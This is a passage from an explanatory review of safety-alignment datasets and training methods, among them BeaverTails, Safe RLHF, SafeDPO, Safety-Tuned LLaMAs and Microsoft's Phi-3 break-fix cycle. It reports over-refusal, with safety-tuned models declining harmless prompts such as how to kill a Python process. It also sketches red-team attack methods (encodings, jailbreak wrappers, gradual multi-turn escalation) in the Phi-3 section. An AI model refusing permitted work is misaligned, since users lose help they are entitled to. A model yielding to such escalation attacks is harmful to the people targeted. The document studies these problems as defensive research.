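| Prompts | 7,774 | 16,851 |
| Different question-answer pairs | 30,207 | 99,734 |
| Safety annotations | 30,207 | 333,963 |
| Share marked unsafe | 57.3% | 55.4% |
| Comparisons for each criterion | 30,144 | 361,903 |

The larger version contains far fewer distinct examples than its name suggests, because about three annotators labeled each one. Violence and incitement is among the most common categories, while child abuse and animal abuse are rare. The categories also overlap. For instance, hate speech and discrimination often occur together.

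Annotators at first judged safety and ranked the responses in one step, but they disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question. After rejecting every batch for two weeks, the researchers split the work into two stages. Breaking the safety judgment into 14 simpler questions raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

In the larger version, annotators agreed on 81.7% of safety labels, but on only 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 51% agreement on the labels and 50% on the comparisons. The safety label is much more reliable than either ranking, which helps to explain why later methods rely on it heavily. However, the annotators were 70 college-educated people with similar cultural backgrounds, so their agreement doesn't show that people elsewhere would agree with them.

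### Safe RLHF: a reward model and a cost model

Dai and colleagues, from the same university, used these labels to split the reward model of ordinary RLHF in two. The reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. For one pair, its loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

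- $y_1$ is the more harmful response and $y_2$ the less harmful one.
- $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their safety labels, $+1$ for unsafe and $-1$ for safe.

The ranking term depends only on the difference between the two costs. The label terms fix the zero point, so that unsafe responses get positive costs and safe ones negative costs. If the cost model gives the serial killer instructions a cost of 3 and the refusal a cost of −2, the loss is 0.18. With costs of 8 and 3, the difference is the same, but the loss rises to 3.06 because the refusal, a safe response, has a positive cost.

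The language model then learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost under a limit:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] + d \leq 0$$

The averages run over prompts and the model's own responses, and $d$ sets the strictness. With $d = 3$, the average cost has to be −3 or lower. To solve this, Dai and colleagues use a multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how much weight the training gives to cost relative to reward, and adjust it as training proceeds:

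$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \, \lambda \, \big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$, an average cost of −1 exceeds the limit by 2, and $\lambda$ rises to about 1.08. An average cost of −5 means the model is safer than necessary, so $\lambda$ falls to about 0.92 and helpfulness counts for more. Over many steps, these small changes keep the model near the limit.

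Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, with new red-team attacks before the second and third. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model.

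These are large improvements, but the starting model had little or no safety training. The test prompts came largely from harm categories and red-teaming, and Dai and colleagues did not report how often the model refused harmless requests. The method also requires a lot of compute, since the reward and cost models are each as large as the language model. Another weakness is that the constraint applies only to the average cost, so very low costs on some prompts can offset high costs on others. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

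Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights in place of the adjustable multiplier. Very high or low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF. Ji and colleagues ran related comparisons on BeaverTails, with GPT-4 judging each trained model against the original Alpaca-7B:

| Training signal | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
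|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings and safety labels (Safe RLHF) | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Helpfulness rankings, with cost from 14 harm classifiers (highest score) | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| One combined preference per BeaverTails pair | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| HH dataset | 64.9% | 66.2% |

A model trained on BeaverTails with one combined preference per pair was only slightly better than the one trained on the HH dataset, so the new prompts and responses alone made little difference. Most of the gain appeared when the researchers used separate labels with a method that could exploit them, but this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

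### PKU-SafeRLHF and its levels of severity

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the successor to BeaverTails, has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labeled question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference pairs. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, and three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generated the responses. For some of the data, annotators also gave a single overall preference.

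The number of harm categories rose from 14 to 19. The new categories include cybercrime, copyright, human trafficking, public health, environmental damage and national security, while self-harm, child abuse, misinformation and controversial topics no longer have categories of their own. The list also reflects where it was made. It includes "splitting the country" among threats to national security and treats organized unauthorized protests as a moderate disruption of public order. A developer in another country may not want a model to learn all of these judgments.

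Each unsafe exchange also has a severity level:

| Level | Typical effect | Response needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort, no broken law | Simple personal measures | Verbally attacking someone |
| Moderate | Serious damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help | Hacking a small business's servers |
| Severe | Large-scale harm to groups | National or international resources | Releasing a virus that causes a pandemic |

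The severity scale depends heavily on how many people a harm affects, so a response that helps someone kill one person can be rated moderate. A developer who removes only the severe examples would leave such responses in the data.

GPT-4 suggested labels and explanations, which the annotators reviewed. The researchers agreed with GPT-4 on 86.2% of judgments and with the annotators on 83.8%. However, annotators who see the same suggestions will tend to agree with GPT-4 and with each other even when the suggestions are wrong.

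One labeled example concerns a company that wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Response A proposes an intermediary and disguised payments, while response B warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Annotators marked A as unsafe, with moderate severity, under privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime. They marked B as safe and ranked it first for harmlessness and also for helpfulness, even though it declines the user's request. In practice, then, the two rankings are less independent than they were designed to be.

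To compare the datasets, Ji and colleagues trained each of the three Alpaca models and measured how often it beat its untrained version:

| Model | BeaverTails, separate preferences | PKU-SafeRLHF, single preference | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B (Llama 1) | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca2-7B (Llama 2) | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
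| Alpaca3-8B (Llama 3) | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

*(helpfulness / harmlessness)*

Separate preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness improved all three models, but even a single preference label on the new data worked better than separate labels on BeaverTails. The quality and origin of the data therefore matter at least as much as whether the labels are separate. For harmlessness, BeaverTails came closest to matching the new data on the original Alpaca-7B, which had written the BeaverTails responses. Developers who train a different small model should probably collect fresh responses from that model.

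### Swapping pairs instead of reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF needs reinforcement learning and two extra models. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces these with a change to the preference pairs and a small addition to the DPO loss. It starts from a stricter goal than Dai and colleagues do, that the model should never produce an unsafe response, even if its responses are safe on average.

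Their derivation gives every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The best possible model under that reward gives unsafe responses zero probability and divides the rest among the safe ones. For this to work, the reference model must already give safe responses some minimum probability on every prompt. With such a reward, a safe response always beats an unsafe one, so Kim and colleagues can correct the helpfulness pairs without ever computing the reward:

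| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What happens to the pair | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Stays as it is | No |
| Safe | Unsafe | Stays as it is | Yes |
| Unsafe | Safe | The responses swap places | Yes |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops out | – |

In the serial killer example, the helpfulness ranking places the instructions above the refusal. SafeDPO swaps the pair so that the refusal becomes the chosen response. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, removing pairs whose preferred response was unsafe, instead of swapping them, was not enough because it left the model with fewer examples of unsafe responses to move away from.

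The safety margin $\delta$ applies to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. With $m$ as the DPO margin of a pair, the loss for that pair becomes:

$$-\log \sigma(m - \delta)$$

Suppose a model has already learned to prefer a refusal, with $m = 2$. Ordinary DPO gives a loss of 0.127, and the gradient with respect to $m$ has a magnitude of only 0.12. With a margin of $\delta = 5$, the loss is 3.05 and the gradient magnitude is 0.95, so training keeps strengthening the preference for the refusal. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the theoretical optimum, but it matters in practice because training always stops before reaching that optimum.

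In *SafeDPO*, Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. According to a summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes, 96.87% of responses were harmless and training was 25 times as fast as with Safe RLHF. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues describe the safety as near-perfect but "at the cost of conservativeness".

An outside comparison supports that warning. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, used PKU-SafeRLHF to apply several methods to base models from eight families, mostly with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Models trained with DPO and SafeDPO were among the best at resisting harmful requests, but they refused more harmless prompts on XSTest and a similar test, and their answers got worse. Both methods also made the chosen responses much less likely than before training, which the DPO loss permits as long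 as the likelihood of the rejected ones falls even more.

Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, Suan, adds a penalty whenever the probability of either response moves away from the reference model. They report that Suan makes models nearly as safe as DPO does, without DPO's loss of quality or increase in refusals. They tuned Suan's settings but ran the other methods with published defaults, so the comparison may favor Suan. They also found that with a very low $\beta$, the quality of DPO's output collapsed so badly that its attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety, which is a reason to be careful with safety scores in general.

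### Safety as a ratio of probabilities

Nguyen and colleagues, whose swap and drop rules are the same as SafeDPO's, derive the safety margin directly from a penalty on unsafe responses. For two responses to the same prompt, the best model under that penalty has this ratio of probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \cdot \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \cdot e^{-\delta (u_w - u_l)/\beta}$$

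- $y_w$ is the more helpful response, and $p$ is the probability that an annotator prefers it for helpfulness.
- $u_w$ and $u_l$ are 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one.
- $\delta$ is the size of the penalty, which plays the same role as SafeDPO's margin.

Suppose the reference model assigns two responses equal probability, and annotators prefer the unsafe one 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no penalty, the best model would be about 58 times as likely to produce the unsafe response as the safe one. A penalty of 5 divides that ratio by $e^{50}$, so the unsafe response practically disappears.

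BSO trains a model to match this ratio. There are many ways to measure the mismatch, and each gives a different loss. One of them gives exactly the SafeDPO loss, which caps a pair's influence on training, however badly the model ranks it. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a version without that cap, in which pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser can have more influence.

On Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, both already post-trained by their developers, BSO gave a better combination of helpfulness and safety than SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. The gain was larger on the smaller model, but that model was sensitive to the settings. A penalty of 30 worked best in the range from 5 to 50. Weaker penalties barely improved safety, and those of 40 or more reduced helpfulness without making the model safer. Helpfulness and safety both worsened sharply when the parameter that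 controls the extra pull was raised from 0.2 to 0.6.

The improvement over SafeDPO is less certain than the derivation. Nguyen and colleagues appear to have chosen the settings using the same test they used for the comparison. They measured safety with a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. In Dai and colleagues' tests, that model matched human safety labels only 85.8% of the time, an error rate large enough to matter when two methods differ by a few points.

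### Whether a yes-or-no label is enough

SafeDPO and BSO use the helpfulness ranking and a yes-or-no safety label, but not the harmlessness ranking. Annotators largely agree with each other, which is a good reason to trust the label. A binary label is also cheap to collect, and a developer can change the policy by relabeling responses without ranking them again.

But the experiments on BeaverTails suggest that the harmlessness rankings contain useful information that safety labels leave out. When Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 yes-or-no classifiers, the model's win rate on harmlessness fell from 82.6% to 64.5%, even with the better of two ways to combine the scores. Dai and colleagues found a similar drop with a single safety classifier. Both results come from reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, so SafeDPO might not gain as much from the rankings.

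Some of these distinctions are about how serious the harm is. The BeaverTails guidelines class both a strong opinion about Trump supporters and help with making weapons as unsafe. They also class an answer as unsafe if it permits eating 4,000 milligrams of salt, although many people eat more than that in a day. SafeDPO swaps all such pairs in the same way and gives them the same margin. If a harmless but opinionated answer is ranked below an evasive one, the model learns to be evasive, which may add to the over-refusal that Cherednichenko and Klypa measured.

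Severity levels could allow a developer to use a smaller margin for minor harm, but minor harm is difficult to recognize. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on PKU-SafeRLHF that separated safe from unsafe exchanges with 93% accuracy. It found only 47% of the exchanges with minor harm, compared with 85% of those with moderate harm and 64% of those with severe harm. The severity labels are least dependable at the boundary between harmless and slightly harmful exchanges, where over-refusal is most likely.

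A single safety label can also hide differences between kinds of harm. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, report that methods with one safety score for all categories of harm produce models that look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. Their method gives each category its own margin, which adapts during training. It requires preference data with category labels, which both BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF provide. Rare categories will still have few pairs to learn from.

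## Safety-Tuned LLaMAs and how few safety examples suffice

Anthropic and Peking University each collected tens of thousands of safety comparisons. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) made small models much safer with a few hundred examples, about 3% of the training data, using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Bianchi and colleagues also developed a way to turn harmful questions into instructions. Microsoft later applied this method to public data, including the HH dataset and BeaverTails, when it trained Phi-3.

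### Turning questions into instructions

Bianchi and colleagues knew of no open dataset suited to teaching refusals by SFT. Anthropic's guidelines for the HH dataset warn that dialogue agents trained on it are likely to be harmful. MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included the HH dataset, refused many malicious instructions. But it often responded to others by saying it didn't understand the question, much like the small models Chehbouni and colleagues later trained.

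Bianchi and colleagues therefore drew 2,000 random questions from another Anthropic collection of red-team conversations. They discarded the original replies, which often contained no refusal, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe ones. Most of the new responses were refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewrote each question as an instruction. Its prompt asked for imperative verbs and gave four sample conversions, the mildest of which turns "Is drinking cool?" into "List reasons why drinking is cool." Each training example then pairs an instruction with a safe response:

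| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Original question | What's the worst insult? |
| Instruction | Compose a list of the worst insults. |
| Response | The assistant says that it avoids insulting language and recommends kindness, even in difficult situations |

The question about drinking can be answered "no", but the instruction presupposes that drinking is cool and calls for supporting arguments. A model can therefore answer the question sensibly and still write one-sided propaganda when told to. Bianchi and colleagues observed this with hateful claims. Even a model trained without safety data gave safe answers when asked for its opinion of a claim, but it complied when told to argue for the claim.

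Safety training on questions alone doesn't fully close this gap. Bianchi and colleagues trained models on the original questions, the instructions, or an even mixture of both. The models trained only on questions complied with malicious instructions more often than the others. A likely cause is that general instruction data mostly pairs commands such as "list" or "write" with answers that comply. If every refusal in the training data follows a question, a model can learn to refuse questions about burglary but still follow commands to write a burglar's guide.

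Rewriting red-team questions as instructions takes little work, so a developer has little reason to train on the questions alone. However, Bianchi and colleagues tested only a few ways of phrasing a request, and other phrasings might also get past the model's refusals.

### Models, tests and scoring

Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, each on 20,000 general instructions from Stanford's Alpaca dataset, adding 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and made four passes over the data.

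They tested the models on seven sets of prompts:

| Test set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | 100 | Requests such as a list of ways to make money illegally |
| Hate speech | 178 | Instructions to justify hateful claims about groups |
| Controversial topics | 40 | Loaded instructions on subjects such as vaccination and immigration |
| Physical safety | 100 | Instructions to defend dangerous advice, such as putting a potato in a car's exhaust pipe to reduce pollution, each with a safe counterpart |
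| Harmful questions | 100 | Questions from the harmlessness half of the HH dataset |
| XSTest | 50 | Safe prompts from an early version of the test |
| General instructions | 50 | Alpaca instructions that the models had not seen in training |

To score harm, Bianchi and colleagues trained a reward model on crowdworkers' ratings of red-team conversations, from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The first version also gave high harm scores to ordinary helpful answers, because its training data contained only red-team conversations. Adding 2,000 helpful examples to the training data fixed this, and the second version showed the same safety trends. They also used OpenAI's content moderation service to score harm.

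Two of the researchers also compared responses from LLaMA 7B models fine-tuned with 0, 500 and 2,000 safety examples. They read responses to 50 prompts from each of three test sets, without knowing which model produced each response.

### What a few hundred examples change

Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harm scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. With 500 examples, LLaMA 7B's average harm score on malicious instructions was 1.22, compared with 1.65 for MPT-7B-Chat. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B followed the same pattern.

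In this experiment, 500 examples make up 2.4% of the training data and 1,000 make up 4.8%. The 3% figure therefore indicates roughly where the models became much safer. Bianchi and colleagues did not identify it as a threshold.

General ability hardly changed:

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 34.8% | 79.7% | 30.2% |
| 500 | 77.1% | 34.8% | 79.5% | 34.2% |
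| 1,000 | 77.2% | 35.2% | 79.3% | 30.8% |
| 2,000 | 77.1% | 34.6% | 79.3% | 33.0% |

The first three benchmarks test reading comprehension, elementary science and physical common sense. The AlpacaEval score is the share of instructions for which ChatGPT preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's. Bianchi and colleagues used only 300 instructions, so the differences on AlpacaEval are within the margin of error.

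These results are good evidence that safety training didn't damage the models' knowledge, but we can learn little from them about over-refusal. The first three benchmarks have fixed answer options, so a model can't lose points by declining to answer.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same experiment with Llama 2 7B in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They used 20,000 Alpaca instructions and random samples of the same safety data. They measured harm on 700 BeaverTails prompts with Bianchi and colleagues' reward model, and the attack success rate on disguised requests from SALAD-Bench with a different judge model.

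| Safety examples added | Share of training data | Average harm score (0–4) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | – |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7.1% |

The first 500 examples achieved 96% of the reduction in harm that 1,000 did. Scores from both judges follow a similar curve, so its shape is unlikely to be an artifact of the reward model.

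Careful selection helps most when there are few examples. Pham and colleagues sorted the data by harm category, using BeaverTails' definitions, and drew refusals evenly from each. With 150 examples, this lowered the harm score to 1.19, compared with 1.48 for a random sample. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.53 for the balanced selection and 0.57 for the random sample.

### Over-refusal grows with the safety data

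As Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples, LLaMA 7B refused more of the safe XSTest prompts. With 2,000 examples, it refused more than half of the safe prompts. In the blind comparison on this test, the researchers often preferred the model trained without safety data.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, measured the growth of over-refusal in newer models, using the same safety data. They also examined which part of a refusal causes it. Most responses in the data begin with a stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and continue with an explanation. Kim and Kim made versions with only the apology, only the explanation, or both. They then counted how many safe XSTest prompts the models failed to answer properly, treating partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures:

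| Safety examples | Llama 3.1 8B, apology only | Llama 3.1 8B, both | Llama 3.1 8B, explanation only | Mistral 7B, apology only | Mistral 7B, both | Mistral 7B, explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 61% | 29% | 44% | 51% | 25% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 25% | 52% | 52% | 29% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 64% | 29% | 57% | 53% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 65% | 30% | 59% | 57% | 32% |

When the safety responses contain only apologies, over-refusal rises steeply as the data grows, at least for Llama. With the usual combination of apology and explanation, it starts high and rises only a little. The high starting point may be due to the proportion of safety data. Kim and Kim mixed their 256 safety examples with only 1,024 general instructions, so safety data already made up a fifth of the mixture, more than twice the largest share in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment.

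Those 256 examples had already reduced compliance with direct harmful requests to 2% or less in both models. More examples could hardly improve safety on these tests, but they still increased over-refusal.

Kim and Kim demonstrated the problem by asking a model how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. They put a few sample exchanges in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. When the samples contained stock apologies, the model apologized and declined to help with "killing a Python process". When they contained only explanations, it described the correct terminal command.

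A stock apology fits every harmful prompt, so a model can learn to produce it in response to any alarming word. An explanation usually depends on what the person asked. Two further results from Llama 3.1 8B with 256 examples support this account. Moving the apology from the beginning of the response to the end raised the share of safe prompts that the model answered properly from 39% to 60%. Among responses without an apology, explanations that named the requested action led to 80% proper answers, compared with 66% for explanations that referred only to "such a request".

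Removing the apology also made models somewhat less safe. Qwen2.5 3B properly answered 72% of the safe prompts after training on explanations alone, compared with 47% after training on both apologies and explanations, but its compliance with one set of malicious instructions rose from 2% to 7%. For a public assistant, the added risk could outweigh the gain in helpfulness.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

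Like Röttger and colleagues, Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that look dangerous. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, tested such prompts on a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had already trained on Alpaca. They compared three training sets of 2,400 examples each:

| Training set | Unsafe responses | Refusals of harmless prompts |
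|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

*(averages over several safety and over-refusal tests)*

The mixture halved over-refusal but lowered safety by about two percentage points. The model still refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts, many of which researchers had designed to provoke refusals.

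*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a 3-billion-parameter model. Adding one harmless prompt framed like an attack for each harmful prompt reduced refusals of plain harmless prompts from 44–55% to 14–19%, depending on how the researchers chose the harmful prompts. The attack success rate on disguised requests rose from about 1% to 3–7%.

### How far the number carries over

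Li and colleagues also found that much larger safety datasets can add very little. After training on a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT, a synthetic safety dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% after training on all 19,000. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, can need even fewer examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten examples made such models about as safe as 1,000 did, though with significant over-refusal.

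Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is harmful, so it must have learned most of this earlier, and the examples only train it to refuse. This would explain why adding more harmful prompts soon stops helping much, while harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones remain useful because they show the model when not to refuse.

Models are harder to train to refuse disguised requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected skilled attackers to get around their models' refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found that training on direct requests alone only slightly improved resistance to disguised ones. To score above 95% on safety, its models needed up to 60,000 safety examples, both direct and disguised, mixed with 150,000 general ones. Pham and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 7% with only 1,000 examples, possibly because their attacks were easier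 to resist.

It is also unclear whether the number of safety examples matters more than their share of the data. Bianchi and colleagues always used 20,000 general instructions, so both rose together. Two more recent studies suggest that developers should at least watch the share:

- *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three rounds of safety training for a 1-billion-parameter Portuguese model. Restoring the share of general data removed most of the over-refusal, but the model still refused to help with a friend in crisis until its developers added more examples of such requests. Their tests during these rounds had only a few dozen prompts.
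- *DataRx* (2026) added safety examples while fine-tuning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on math problems. With one safety dataset, a small share greatly reduced the attack success rate, but larger shares sometimes raised it again, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of harm.

Bianchi and colleagues saw similar trends at 7 and 13 billion parameters but did not study whether the number of safety examples needed changes with model size. Meta later found that a smaller model needed a larger share of safety data than a bigger one.

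The 3% finding comes from SFT alone, so it also doesn't establish how many preference pairs a developer needs. Microsoft used its safety data for both SFT and DPO. A few hundred demonstrations might have been enough to get Phi-3 to start refusing, but the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiment gives no estimate for the DPO stage.

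## Microsoft's Phi models and the adaptation of public preference data

In April 2024, Microsoft released Phi-3, a series of small models whose safety training drew on the HH dataset and BeaverTails. The smallest, Phi-3-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters and runs on a phone. Microsoft changed both datasets before using them, replacing responses, turning questions into instructions, and adding its own examples when its testers found a fault. It kept nearly the same method through Phi-4-mini in 2025, so the method can be judged on results from several generations of models.

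### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft calls its procedure a "break-fix" cycle. Each round has five stages:

1. The post-training team prepares safety data, partly by modifying public datasets and partly by generating new ones.
2. The team mixes this data with ordinary preference data and trains the model on the mixture, first with SFT and then with DPO.
3. The team runs automated tests of safety and general quality, and picks release candidates.
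4. A separate red team attacks the candidates.
5. The test results and the red team's findings show which weaknesses remain, and these determine what data the next round adds.

The post-training team alternates between the second and third stages. It trains several versions on different selections of data and compares them before the red team sees any. The quality tests are meant to catch versions that have become safer but write worse.

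Microsoft repeated the cycle several times and reports that this mitigated many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically can. That is plausible, since developers can only collect examples of a model's faults once the model exists. But Microsoft does not describe comparing the repeated cycle with a single training run on the combined data from all rounds. Much of the benefit may come from the extra data, and a developer who already had that data might not need to repeat the rounds.

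### What happened to the public data

Microsoft says its changes to the public datasets included having GPT-4 write new responses and using Bianchi and colleagues' method to convert questions into instructions. It also built in-house datasets to address specific risks that the red team had reported, and used each one for SFT or DPO, depending on where it was effective.

Microsoft has published neither the Phi-3 safety data nor the proportions of the mixture. The record below is therefore invented, as is the exact order of its steps:

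| Step | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| Public dataset | A user asks whether inventing a medical emergency would get them out of a parking fine. The chosen response is "I'm not sure what you mean", and the rejected one recommends claiming chest pains. |
| Conversion | The question becomes an instruction to write an appeal that invents a medical emergency. |
| Regeneration | GPT-4 writes a new response, which declines to invent anything and offers to help with an honest appeal. |
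| SFT | The model learns to reproduce GPT-4's response. |
| DPO | GPT-4's response is the chosen one. The rejected one is an appeal with the invented emergency. |
| Red team | A tester asks for help with an honest appeal, improves it over several turns, and then asks for one more sentence about chest pains that never happened. The model adds it. |
| New in-house data | The whole conversation becomes the prompt of a new pair. The chosen response keeps the letter and declines the false sentence, and the rejected one is the model's own reply. |
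| Next round | The new pair joins the other safety data and many ordinary pairs, such as a good and a bad summary of an article. |

Using the model's own reply as the rejected response follows the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes how Microsoft used unwanted outputs this way in DPO. Such pairs should work better than those in BeaverTails, because Phi-3 might never have produced the rejected responses in that dataset.

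Regenerating the responses fixes the worst fault of the HH dataset, which is that most of its chosen harmlessness responses are unfit for SFT. For SFT alone, a developer could ignore the rejected responses and use the public datasets as collections of prompts.

Regenerating responses also discards much of what made the datasets valuable. Anthropic's workers and the BeaverTails annotators judged particular responses, and their labels don't carry over to a new response from GPT-4. To the extent that Microsoft regenerated responses, Phi-3 learned from GPT-4's refusals, which depend on OpenAI's training and on any instructions Microsoft gave GPT-4. Microsoft says only that it used "a variety of approaches", so it may have kept some of the original pairs.

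GPT-4 also played the attacker in some of the red team's conversations, and both the user and the judge in Microsoft's automated tests. If GPT-4 fails to recognize some kind of harm, that harm could be missing from the training data and the test results. The main protection against this is the red team, whose members checked the automatic scores by hand and carried out some attacks themselves.

### How the red team attacked

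The red team based its attacks on the most common ways in which users might get harmful content out of a model. Microsoft divides them by the skill of the attacker and the length of the conversation:

| | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled attacker | Asks directly for harmful content | GPT-4 plays a user who keeps asking for harmful content, for five or eight turns |
| Intermediate attacker | Encodes the request or wraps it in a well-known jailbreak | Gets the model to say "yes" to a series of prompts first, or escalates gradually from harmless requests |

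PyRIT, an open-source Microsoft tool, automated much of this work. It generates prompts, applies encodings and jailbreaks, runs the conversations with GPT-4 and scores the responses. Testers applied the gradual escalation by hand. They tested Phi-3 only in English, because Microsoft hadn't trained it on curated multilingual data.

The tests covered attackers only up to intermediate skill, so the results are little evidence of what experts could do, and no evidence of what people could do by retraining the downloaded weights. Microsoft's testers also ran the same attacks on Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3, but the company's paper doesn't report those results, so readers can't tell whether Phi-3 resisted them better than its competitors.

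### Two lists of harms

The red team's harm categories, from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, were "not necessarily the same" as those in the preference data, as Microsoft notes. The HH dataset has no list of harms at all, so the closest comparison is with the 14 categories of BeaverTails:

| Category that Microsoft names for the red team | Nearest categories in BeaverTails |
|---|---|
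| Current events | Controversial topics; dangerous misinformation |
| Phishing and cybersecurity | Financial crime and theft; privacy violations |
| Fairness and bias | Discrimination |
| Hate speech | Hate speech |
| Sexual content | Sexual content |
| Violence | Violence and incitement |
| – | Drugs and weapons; self-harm; terrorism and organized crime; child abuse; animal abuse; non-violent unethical behavior |

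The BeaverTails categories match Microsoft's list of red-team harms well for hate speech, sexual content and violence, but poorly for cybersecurity. A request for a phishing email resembles the fraud requests in BeaverTails, but BeaverTails has no category for malicious code. Microsoft's list omits self-harm and weapons, which BeaverTails covers, though the red team may well have tested for them, since Microsoft presents the list as a selection.

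Microsoft's account of Phi-3 supports the claim that the model is aligned to the company's harm taxonomy only in the sense that a red team looked for failures in each category and Microsoft then corrected them. It does not support the claim that Microsoft sorted the training data by the taxonomy and made sure that every category had enough examples. The public data added prompts that other people had collected for other purposes.

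The difference matters for rare harms. If the public data contains few examples of a category and the red team doesn't test it, or tests it with too few prompts, the cycle will not reveal the gap. Animal abuse is rare in BeaverTails and not among the categories Microsoft names, so a deployer who cares about it should test for it separately.

### The 75% reduction in harmful content

Microsoft ran a set of the red team's prompts on the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of the cycle. The models produced 75% less harmful content afterwards, averaged over several harm categories.

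Microsoft created its in-house datasets in response to the red team's findings, then used the same team's prompts to measure the improvement. It doesn't say whether it kept these prompts out of the training data, or whether they came from earlier or later rounds of red teaming. Even if the training data contained none of them, the training would have targeted the same kinds of failure they test for.

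Suppose the red team has 1,000 prompts, and the model responds harmfully to 400 of them before training and 100 afterwards, a 75% reduction. If the 400 failures guided the new training data, 1,000 prompts from a different team might produce 200 harmful responses instead of 100. The 75% figure would be good evidence that Microsoft fixed most of the failures its testers found, but it would probably be too high as an estimate for harmful requests in general.

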